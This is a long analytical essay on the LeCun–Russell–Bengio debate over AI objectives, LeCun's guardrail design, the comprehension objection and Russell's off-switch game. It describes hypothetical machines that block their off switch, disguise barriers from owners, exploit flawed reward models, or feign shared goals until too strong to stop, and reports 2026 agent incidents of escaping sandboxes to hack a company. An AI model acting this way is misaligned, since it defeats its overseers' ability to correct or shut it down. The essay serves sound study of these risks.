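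If climate change is a threat on that scale, LeCun's claim is false as he stated it. The example is also better evidence than Facebook about correcting a bad objective, because on Russell's account the entity with the bad objective worked to stop others from changing it. It is a weaker model of a machine, because companies consist of people with several motives, and their customers wanted the fuel. LeCun had already objected that such problems "have nothing to do with AI per se" and belong to law, economics and ethics. They may belong there, but that doesn't make them easy to solve, and he was relying on society's record with them to show that machines would be manageable.

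### A second AI to set the objective

Bengio raised the possibility that future systems could be clever enough to foil attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun replied that if people can build such a system, they can build an equally powerful one to set its objective. He compared the second system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network produces pictures and a discriminator network scores how real they look. Engineers train the two together so that each improves against the other.

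Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. Critics, the parts of some learning systems that predict how much reward will follow, also tend to be biased. Engineers therefore use the critic's prediction as a baseline that makes the measured rewards less noisy, rather than as the objective. If they freeze a discriminator and train a generator against it, the generator ends up producing a single kind of picture.

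A judge that is right on average can still cause this problem. Suppose it scores a set of plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten plans will score about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 3.2. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but a wider search finds its larger errors. A discriminator also has real photographs to learn from, whereas a judge of objectives would need equally reliable examples of what people want, including in situations that nobody has yet faced.

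Bengio later took up a version of the idea at LawZero. He launched the organization in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes an AI that pursues no goals of its own, estimates whether another system's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and rejects the action if it is. Because this AI only vetoes actions, an agent gains nothing by raising its score beyond what it needs to pass. But an agent that keeps trying plans until one passes could still find a harmful plan that the AI mistakenly allows.

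### LeCun's guardrail design

In 2022, LeCun published a design that gave safeguard terms a definite place. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a machine that chooses actions by planning. Its world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions, its cost module scores the predicted states, and its "actor" searches for the series with the lowest total cost. The machine carries out the first action or first few, looks at the result and plans again. The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

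C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which mainly learns to predict future intrinsic cost so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. Each cost is a weighted sum of smaller terms, and a module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from a few months earlier, listed breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs and left open how exactly to train the critic.

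In the thread, LeCun had wanted objectives that people could update, with a trainable part through which handlers could teach the machine to behave. But in the paper, he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or "to external modifications", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. A fixed cost is harder for the machine or an intruder to corrupt, but also harder for the designers to correct. The critic doesn't fully make up for this, because a critic that learns to predict the intrinsic cost will reproduce any mistake in it. Keeping the cost's terms fixed is also not enough unless something stops the configurator from setting a safety term's weight close to zero.

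By July 2023, in slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) was calling the safety terms a "guardrail objective" and describing them as immutable. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he applied guardrail costs to every predicted step of a plan and at every level of planning, from "get to Paris" down to going out into the street. He wrote that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction".

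The coffee problem fits this design. Suppose the task cost is 1 if the coffee doesn't arrive, and the guardrail cost is 1 for disabling the human. The expected cost is then 0.05 for leaving the human alone, 1 for disabling the human and 0.01 for blocking the switch. The planner blocks the switch, as before, because no one has written a guardrail against it.

How strictly a guardrail binds also matters. In the slides, the machine minimises the objectives together. If that means adding them up, a large enough task can outweigh a guardrail. A stock-market machine with 1,000 left to earn and a 5% chance of being switched off stands to lose 50 on average, so a penalty of 1 for disabling the human would no longer deter it. LeCun's wording in August 2025 was stricter. Crest Africa reported that he wanted to hardwire AI systems so that the only actions they can take serve the objectives people give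 them, "subject to guardrails". His examples were submission to humans, empathy and simpler rules such as "don't run people over". No task can outweigh an absolute limit, but a car that may not take any risk of hitting someone could never drive, so the designers have to decide how much risk to allow.

Even a well-written guardrail checks only what the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that a child will step out from behind a van, the plan will pass the check. LeCun's Harvard slides list unsolved problems that include planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. "Safe by construction" therefore describes what the design would achieve if engineers solved these problems and chose the right guardrails.

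### What goes into the fixed cost

Steven Byrnes made the most detailed criticism of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argued that nobody knows how to code the intrinsic cost so that a machine able to do advanced scientific work would also care about people or stay under their control.

Byrnes began with the drives LeCun had suggested, which include hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that no one can refuse to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to gain control over its situation. The list seems to conflict with LeCun's 2019 article, which had argued that machines would lack a survival instinct because they never evolved. Here LeCun himself proposes building in "instinctive fears" of dangerous conditions, because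 robots are expensive to break. Byrnes considered the reply that engineers could remove these drives, but he thought a machine might need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell would create the same subgoals anyway.

LeCun also proposed social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. He didn't say how to build them. Byrnes guessed that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would then train a network to imitate the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagined a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they thank it deliriously. The frozen network might rate this scene as highly as possible. The robot might also discover that films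 with certain strange textures score higher than any real person's happiness.

Byrnes's main technical point is that the planner will search for such errors, because it looks for whatever has the lowest cost, including situations unlike anything the raters saw. LeCun's design adds a trained critic to that cost, and the planner can exploit the critic's mistakes about unfamiliar plans in the same way. Bengio had made nearly the same objection to LeCun in 2019, when he said that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator does not work and that engineers don't use critics as objectives.

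Byrnes acknowledged that he was criticising his own reconstruction. He accepted that kind drives are possible in principle, since something in human brains produces them, but added that nobody knows for sure whether the technical problem can be solved at all. His criticism is an argument rather than an experiment, and LeCun called his own paper a position paper. Neither provides a working example to support the claim that simple terms in the objective would be enough.

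### The incidents of 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (Observer, 2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, is building systems that predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. His view of safeguards has changed little, but he now has to explain real failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. When Forlini asked him about this and similar cases in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he called them "totally preventable" and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

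LeCun took the same position in Seoul on 12 October. According to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said that recent security incidents with AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risk.

If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, designers could have prevented the incidents, but in 2019 he argued that they would prevent such things. By his own account, some of the most skilled developers in the world have now built powerful agents and contained them badly. His remark that the agents did what people asked also resembles Russell's complaint about the standard model, in which a machine carries out an objective that leaves something out. The Harvard slides propose to solve alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes, which works only if the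 sandboxes contain the systems being tested.

LeCun can reply that these agents are far from the super-intelligent machines he was discussing, and that people survived the failures and can learn from them. He can also point out that he had warned against the technology. In his Harvard slides, he described large language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, as "not controllable" without a major redesign. But in that case, the leading companies have spent years building and selling machines that, in his own opinion, lack proper safeguards.

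## The objection that a capable machine would understand what was meant

LeCun's safeguards work only if the designers think of the right ones. If the comprehension objection is correct, they can leave much more unsaid. A machine clever enough to outwit everyone who tries to stop it must surely be clever enough to know that "fetch the coffee" did not mean "fetch it at any price". As an argument, this comes to three premises and a conclusion:

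1. To threaten people on a large scale, a machine would have to be broadly competent.
2. Broad competence includes modelling what people mean.
3. A machine that models what people mean acts on it.
4. Therefore, a machine capable enough to be dangerous will not do harm by misreading its goal.

The first premise is plausible for a machine that seizes power, since it would have to plan, persuade and react to resistance. But the premise is false for dangers in general. LeCun himself pointed out, in an exchange that only Parlons Futur kept, that a virus can kill a person even though it can't come close to predicting what a human mind will do.

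The conclusion rules out only accidents of interpretation. Perfectly understanding an order to poison a reservoir does not make a machine any safer. The conclusion also assumes that the machine receives its goal as something to interpret. The machine in Russell's coffee problem has no instruction to interpret. It has a reward of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other, and "fetch the coffee" is only how people describe that reward.

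### Four meanings of "understand"

There is a gap between the second premise and the third, and it is easy to miss because "understand" has several meanings. Suppose an owner tells a household robot to clear the mess out of the study, where heaps of research notes lie among dirty cups. The robot might understand the owner in any of these senses:

- Prediction: it can forecast that the owner will be furious if the notes disappear.
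- Interpretation: it takes "mess" to mean the cups and not the notes.
- Caring: it leaves the notes alone because the owner wants them, even if throwing everything out would be quicker.
- Reference: its engineers defined its objective by what the owner wants, rather than by, say, the area of bare floor.

The second premise is about skill at prediction and interpretation. The third requires the robot to use that skill on its owner's behalf, which follows only if the robot cares what the owner wants or has an objective that refers to those wants. Critics of the objection usually summarize this as "knowing is not caring." A burglar can use the same skill against the owner, by guessing which drawer the owner would least like him to open, or by reading a note about the key under the mat exactly as the owner meant it.

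A robot's objective can also refer to its owner's wishes without the robot caring about them. The engineers might define the objective by the owner's wishes but measure those wishes by a rating out of five each evening. The robot could then throw the notes away and hide the fact until after the rating. It would be pursuing the rating, even though its written objective refers to what the owner wants. Conversely, many children come to care about their parents' wishes although nobody ever wrote them an objective.

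### The dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, stated the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), five years before the Facebook thread. He attacked a family of stories in which a machine sets out to make people happy and does something monstrous. In one, which Gary Marcus told in the New Yorker, the machine puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

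Loosemore saw a "glaring inconsistency" here. The machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence might involve doing something to people violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested the jars.

The word "believes" matters here because Muehlhauser's machine needs no false belief about benevolence to pick whatever scores highest on its own measure of happiness. It could do so knowing that everyone regards the jars as an atrocity.

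The same confusion appeared in an older dispute, in which Loosemore sided with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had imagined engineers who train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and then use its classifications to define a machine's goal. Once the machine is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because the network classifies them as smiles. Hibbard replied in 2006 that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

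A machine can contain two face recognisers. One is part of its general knowledge of the world, and in a superintelligent machine it would be excellent. The other is part of the goal and determines the score. Hibbard was surely right that the machine could tell the faces apart, but Yudkowsky worried that this ability would have no influence on the score. He thought critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the machine's code and corrects the programmer's mistakes.

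Loosemore answered that no ghost is necessary, because another part of the program, which he called checking code, could compare the machine's motivation with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found it odd that a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before it acts would rewire them before asking.

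Loosemore has a point, because a rule against acting without approval also forbids rewiring the people who give the approval, provided the rule takes priority over everything else. Yudkowsky's example was different because the machine had to maximise satisfaction, and a maximiser has no special reason to ask first. Whoever writes the checking code decides whether the machine gets a rule or a quantity to maximise, so Loosemore's argument depends on a competent designer as much as LeCun's does.

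In his more ambitious argument, Loosemore tried to do without one. He thought the frightening stories assume a particular design, with explicit goal statements and a procedure that picks the action with the highest expected utility. He claimed that people who imagine such machines also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion never checks its reasoning for errors, even when its programmers tell it that it made one. But a superintelligent machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut some of its searches short. Loosemore concluded that it could not tolerate the contradiction between this knowledge and the doctrine. It would rewrite itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many weak constraints settle each decision together and no single goal can override the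 rest. He inferred that even the worst-designed machine would end up safe.

The contradiction need not arise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the machine's measure of happiness gives 10 if the drip works, 0 if it fails and 6 if people go on with their ordinary lives. The machine is 90% confident that the drip will work, so it expects 9 from the drip and prefers it. When its programmers protest, the machine takes this as a sign that its reasoning may contain a mistake, and lowers its confidence to 70%. It now expects 7, and still prefers the drip. The machine accepts that it can be wrong, and would drop the plan if its confidence fell below 60%. But the programmers were telling it that the drip is a bad thing, and it has used their protest only to revise its estimate of whether the drip will produce the score.

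To get the result he wanted, Loosemore would have to give the machine doubts about the score itself. A critic made a similar point in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, arguing that on Yudkowsky's view the machine would listen to the protests and understand them, even if they didn't change what it did. The self-repair is doubtful for the same reason. A redesign that gives up the drip would lower the machine's score by 1 point on its present measure, so the machine has a reason to avoid that redesign, much as the coffee machine had a reason to avoid new terms in its objective.

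Loosemore's remarks about design have held up better than his conclusion. He pointed out that nobody had built a human-level machine of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people already existed as working examples of swarm relaxation systems. This is a fair objection to calling the behaviour of unbuilt machines inevitable. It is weaker evidence that swarm relaxation systems are safe, because many people harm others while understanding exactly what their victims want.

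### Admirable dead people

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more modest case in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea that machines will become intelligent more or less easily while ethics remains extremely hard for them. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2015.

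Davis gave a good argument for the second premise. Bostrom had credited a superintelligence with superpowers of social manipulation. Davis argued that a master manipulator has to know what people consider moral, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in manipulating people. Understanding a story requires the same knowledge. So a machine would come to understand human ethics as it gained the abilities that made it dangerous.

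The example is awkward for the third premise, though, because a manipulator studies people's morals to get around them. If a dangerous machine would understand ethics for this reason, its understanding is a reason to fear it more.

Davis argued in one sentence that once a machine understands morality, making it behave morally should pose little extra technical difficulty. Designers would still have to make it do so, and Davis proposed a method. They would choose a set of admirable dead people whom the machine knows from biographies, then instruct it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because a machine might manipulate the preferences of the living. Davis offered this as a minimum standard, enough to prevent extermination and enslavement. He did not want the machine to look for a higher morality of its own, in case it concluded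 that humans were vermin, and said he would feel safer with one that followed the morality of 1700.

If a machine could understand what its designers meant, they could write one short rule and rely on the machine to apply it to cases they had never considered. Richard Mallah's complaint in the thread, that there are too many caveats to write down, would then be much weaker.

But the rule is an English sentence, and it protects people only if the machine is already disposed to follow instructions as people intend them. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* describes the resulting problem of timing. If engineers build the rule in before the machine is intelligent, they have to define a person and that person's preferences in code themselves. If they wait until the machine can write those definitions, they need another safeguard in place before they can trust its answer. The reply adds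 that progress in ethics is harder to check than progress in computer vision. People can see whether a program has recognised a cat, but they disagree about what is right, and a machine that gets ethics wrong doesn't necessarily become less powerful.

Davis did not rely on comprehension alone to guarantee good conduct. He wanted every machine to have an off switch, and suggested putting a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that could cut the power or set off a small grenade. He also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

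### Foolish machines and foolish designers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more sweeping. Brooks (2017), in *[FoR&AI] The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of hysteria about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. He also counted AI with "values different from ours" that might try to destroy us among the things that are not going to happen, in a passage that Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) reproduced from the MIT Technology Review. Someone could reach this prediction about what machines will value through the comprehension objection, or by trusting the designers.

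In December 2022, three years after the thread, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned the idea of a machine that waits for people to give it a goal. In her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalled learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When she made a mistake, she could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had intended, which it did surprisingly often.

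She also described a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized front-bumper collisions, and the Roomba started driving backwards.

The Roomba is a useful test for the comprehension objection. The programmer's mistake was in the reward, which counted only speed and hits to the front bumper, so the Roomba could score well by driving backwards. A cleverer Roomba might well have known that the programmer wanted his furniture left alone, but that understanding would not have changed what the reward counted, and greater intelligence would have helped it discover the trick sooner.

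More fundamentally, Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task while lacking common sense and having only the goals people gave it. She found nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support this possibility. In humans, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thought a generally intelligent machine would be much more likely to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

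If Mitchell is right, prediction and caring develop together, and the burglar is a poor model for a machine. That would trouble LeCun as much as Russell, since LeCun wanted engineers to hard-wire part of the objective. But people have absorbed cruelty from their cultures as readily as kindness, so a machine that developed its values in a similar way might develop terrible ones, and Mitchell did not promise otherwise. Unlike Davis, she thought notions such as kindness were far more complex than anything machines had yet learned from watching people, and she considered getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI.

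Steven Pinker's version is the most relevant to how people read the thread, because it contains two complaints that sound alike. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he ridiculed the idea that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He also ridiculed the idea that an AI brilliant enough to remake the world would be foolish enough to cause havoc through simple misunderstandings. The first is the designers' good sense argument, and the second is the comprehension objection.

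LeCun's objection is about the people who design the machine. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a fantasy world where people are smart enough to design superintelligent machines, "yet ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards". He makes no claim about what the machine would understand. Hibbard's sentence about the smiley faces is easy to confuse with LeCun's because it has almost the same structure, but it describes a machine instead of people.

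### Rossi's coffee machine

In the surviving copies of the thread, only Francesca Rossi applies the word "understand" to a machine. She thought it would be odd to build a coffee-fetching system that can kill people or prevent its own shutdown, but not give it "guidelines and priorities to constrain its freedom, so it can understand" that coffee is not worth a human life.

The "so" in Rossi's comment makes the understanding a result of the guidelines. Nothing in her comment suggests that a machine would reach the same understanding by being clever if its designers left the guidelines out. Plenty of machines could register that humans rank a life above a cup of coffee, but Rossi wanted that ranking to limit what the machine does. She was therefore talking about caring, and about an objective that would produce it.

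On a more generous reading, she might have meant that a sensible machine needs only a few guidelines and can work out the rest, as Davis's machine does from the example of admirable dead people. But the rest of her comment counts against capability alone being enough. She agreed with Russell that it would be easy to build a coffee machine that is not aligned with human values, and asked why anyone would do so. The machine she imagined could kill people and prevent anyone from turning it off. If machines that capable understood and respected what people meant, building a misaligned one would be hard.

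Rossi explained her optimism later in the thread. She thought a suitable combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning could both advance AI's capabilities and bring researchers closer to solving value alignment. This link between capability and safety depends on the methods researchers choose. She didn't suggest that more capable systems would automatically be aligned.

### Children, handlers and learned values

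"We fix our children's hardwired values by teaching them how to behave," LeCun wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. By his account, parents are trying to change the child's values. His remark can sound like the comprehension objection, because a child has to understand what the parents are saying to learn from it. But understanding a rule isn't sufficient, since parents usually have to keep teaching a child to follow it after the child has grasped it.

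His account of law is more explicit. A thief knows what legislators want, and if that knowledge were enough to make people obey the law, societies would not need the penalties LeCun described.

LeCun's proposal to let handlers train part of a machine's objective is a case of reference, because the objective comes to depend on what the handlers approve of. Comprehension would still help the machine learn from them. If a handler scolds a robot for dragging a chair across a wooden floor, a dull robot might learn not to drag that chair, while a brighter one might learn not to scratch the floor with anything. The brighter robot needs fewer lessons, but it still needs a handler to give them and an objective that the lessons can change. Near the end of the thread, LeCun proposed this kind of teaching for "minor aspects" of the objective, which leaves the major ones to the engineers.

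Bengio was more willing to rely on what a machine can learn, since he hoped learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules. A machine with a good grasp of why people objected in the past may recognise a new case that they would also object to, even if no rule covers it. Predicting these objections helps with safety here only because the engineers use what the machine learns about morality as its objective. Bengio presented this as something to investigate, and wrote that there were "lots of unknown unknowns about learning moral objective functions".

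Bengio also wrote, in his last comment, that smarter agents can more easily cheat by exploiting a misalignment. According to the comprehension objection, a smarter agent would instead recognise the misalignment as a mistake and not exploit it. Yuri Barzov had a similar fear to Bengio's, that a machine much more powerful than its makers would magnify their imperfections. He also responded to the comparison with children, arguing that children spoiled by rewards can grow up to be criminals.

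An obvious place to raise the comprehension objection was in reply to Mallah, who said there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective. Somebody could have answered that a capable machine would fill in the caveats for itself, as a good assistant does. Nobody does so in Pace's copy of the thread. The copy has gaps, so somebody could have made that reply, but in his many later comments LeCun turned to laws, education and the ease of editing a machine's objective.

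Zador came close to this objection when he said that the killer coffee robot is not "a particularly natural or likely or good solution". His reasons concerned what works in nature and in the long run, not what the machine understands about people, though a reader could take him to mean that an intelligent machine would see how unnatural the solution is. He also agreed with Bengio that value alignment is important and unsolved. His later argument with Rob Bensinger might have shown whether he would go further, but neither copy includes it.

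### HAL 9000

LeCun had discussed a good test case for this objection only weeks earlier. At the start of *Yann LeCun*, an August 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL decides to get rid of the astronauts because it believes they will interfere with the mission. It understands language well enough to converse fluently with the crew and read their lips when they try to talk in private.

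LeCun called the plot an example of value misalignment. If people give a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing anyone, he said, then the machine, "given the power, will do stupid things" or "damaging things" to achieve it. He thought people would likewise do bad things spontaneously if laws did not hold them back. Someone who held the comprehension objection would instead have called the plot absurd, because such an intelligent computer must have known that its makers did not want the crew dead.

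Fridman then asked LeCun how he would improve on HAL. LeCun said he would not ask the machine to keep secrets or lie, because the conflict between what it knew and what it was allowed to say broke it. He also wanted engineers to hard-wire a set of rules something like the Hippocratic oath, although he considered Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics impractical. Designers would make both changes, and neither would improve HAL's understanding of people.

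He did say that people need to be flexible enough to break a rule when it obviously shouldn't apply. A machine with that flexibility would have to interpret what a rule was for. But his example was the rules that already govern society, and he did not claim that a machine would develop this judgement by itself. He also thought it was too early to design such objectives, since nobody yet had an autonomous intelligent machine to give them to.

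The comprehension objection should therefore not be attributed to LeCun. He expected a powerful machine without constraints to do harm, but he trusted engineers to supply the constraints. The surviving comments don't show Rossi or anyone else holding the objection either. Readers who remember it as part of the debate have probably confused LeCun's stupid designers with Hibbard's stupid machine.

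## When knowing the designers' intent changes what a machine does

Rob Bensinger, who argued with Zador in the second Facebook thread, had answered the comprehension objection six years earlier in an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values, with disastrous results. The man reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody built it to hate him, so the disaster can't have happened. He overlooks the possibility that the machine understood the wish perfectly but had no motive to grant it in the sense he meant.

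Bensinger compared the machine's knowledge to a map. People are part of the world, so a superintelligent machine's map could include an accurate account of what they value. The machine's goal is separate from the map, and improving the map doesn't change the goal. The machine could predict that its programmers would wish they had written the goal differently and still pursue the goal as written.

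In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explained how a machine's goal can differ from what its programmers intended. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to write a function that scores possible worlds by how much happiness they contain, but programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer has to use a stand-in. The machine may then satisfy the stand-in in a way its programmers would hate, which Bostrom called "perverse instantiation". A summary of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies uses the goal of making people smile as an example. Programmers would think of jokes because human habits of thought hide the other options from them, but a machine without those habits might paralyse people's faces.

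Bostrom also considered the objection that this is not what the programmers meant. He replied that the machine may well understand that, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they intended. Their intentions would affect its actions only so far as knowing them helped it produce smiles. For example, it might study their intentions so it could pretend to share them until it was too strong to stop.

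Russell's version is a reply to Rodney Brooks. Brooks had claimed that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, which came out within weeks of the Facebook debate, answered that such behaviour is inevitable on Brooks's own description. The argument is easier to follow in Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which he based on a chapter of the book:

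1. Brooks supposes that the best plan for achieving the machine's goals causes problems for people.
2. These are problems because they damage something people value.
3. The goals must therefore have left that thing out.
4. A machine that carries out the best plan may know about the damage, but nothing in its goals counts against it.

The third step has a small gap, because the goals might include the damaged thing but give it too little weight. A traffic system designed to reduce both journey times and noise could still keep residents awake all night if its engineers set the weight on noise too low. The gap doesn't help Brooks, since the machine would go ahead anyway. But the behaviour is inevitable only for a machine that carries out the best plan for a fixed goal, which is Russell's standard model. Brooks could deny that intelligent machines will work that way, and the argument gives him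 no reason to change his mind.

Russell took the general principle from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrated it with a self-driving car that accepts any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. The thesis is enough to refute the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour, but it leaves open how often the machines people actually build will understand but still behave badly.

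### What the knowledge is worth in the coffee problem

For the coffee machine with a penalty for disabling its owner but none for blocking its off switch, the expected value was 0.99 if it blocked the switch and 0.95 if it left the switch alone. Knowing that the owner would hate to find the switch blocked doesn't change either number, because neither depends on her wishes.

The knowledge can still change what the machine does by improving its predictions. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner would notice a plain barrier and cut the power at the mains before the coffee arrived. A machine that fails to predict this assigns the barrier an expected value of 0.99. A machine that predicts it assigns 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49, so it leaves the switch alone. Understanding the owner makes the machine behave better here, but only because she can act on her displeasure. If the machine can also disguise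 the barrier for a further penalty of 0.02, the expected value rises to 0.97, and the same understanding helps it choose a good disguise.

Russell similarly said in Scientific American that people who say they can just switch off a dangerous machine treat superintelligent machines as too stupid to think of that possibility. Anyone who expects a machine to understand what its owner meant by "fetch the coffee" should also expect it to understand why she is walking towards the switch.

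The result is different if the reward mentions her wishes. Suppose the engineers subtract 0.1 whenever the machine does something the owner would object to. The machine now has to estimate how likely she is to object, and leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.95:

| Machine's estimate that she would object to a barrier | Blocking, if the reward ignores her wishes | Blocking, with a penalty of 0.1 |
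|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Only the machine in the bottom right-hand corner, which has the penalty term and understands the owner well, leaves the switch alone. A machine that understands her but lacks the term blocks the switch, as does one that has the term but understands her badly. The machine multiplies the size of the penalty by the estimate, so each has little effect if the other is close to zero.

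With both in place, comprehension lets the engineers use one term to cover everything she would object to, instead of listing barriers, disguises and smooth talk separately. LeCun's safeguards alone could not do this. The term has to refer to her actual objections and not to the complaints she makes, or the machine could hide the barrier from her.

### An objective the machine has to learn

Pinker had argued that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals are both part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install. Russell replied that machines had been able to balance conflicting goals since the early days of decision theory. But a machine balances only the goals it has, and these may not include everything people care about.

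He did find something useful in the objection. If a machine changed the colour of the sky as a side effect of some other project and ignored everyone's obvious distress, people would call it stupid. Russell thought this was because people notice one another's displeasure and usually want to avoid causing it, even if they had no idea beforehand that anyone cared about the colour of the sky. They care about other people's preferences, and they know that they don't know them all. He proposed building both characteristics into machines, and stated the proposal as three principles:

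1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything that would matter to someone choosing between two complete future lives after watching a detailed film of each. He doesn't want engineers to write these preferences down. He also doesn't expect a machine to become bad by learning from bad people, just as criminologists don't become criminals by studying crime. The machine learns that a corrupt official wants bribes without coming to want them itself. Russell used the same distinction between knowing and caring against Brooks.

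Russell's later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the mathematical form of the proposal, which he calls an assistance game. A human and a robot both try to maximise the same payoff, but at the start only the human knows what it is. The robot begins with a probability for each possible payoff and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. The human may behave differently because the robot is there, for instance by making coffee slowly so that the robot can see where the filters are.

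Russell brought the idea into the 2019 thread as the "theory of uncertain objectives". He wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that it would make machines "minimally invasive", meaning they would leave alone any part of the world whose value was unclear to them. This makes sense because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A vase on a table is some evidence that its owner wants it there, even if the robot knows nothing else about vases.

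### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human choose between allowing the action and switching the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's ignorance as an opening move by Nature, a standard device in game theory. Nature draws the value of the action at random, and the human knows the result but the robot knows only the odds.

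Suppose the robot is about to grind coffee beans at six in the morning. There is a 0.7 chance that the owner wants this, in which case it is worth 10 to her. There is a 0.3 chance that her baby has just fallen asleep, in which case the noise costs her 20. She knows which it is. The options come out as follows:

- Grind at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let her decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

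The robot does best by letting her decide. Its expected value is 6 higher than if it grinds immediately, because she switches it off when the baby is asleep and so prevents an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If *U* is the value of the action to the human, acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

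Switching off Russell's original coffee machine prevents it from achieving its only objective. The robot in this game aims to avoid harming its owner, and her attempt to switch it off is evidence that its action would harm her. Her intentions affect what the robot does because they are evidence about its own objective.

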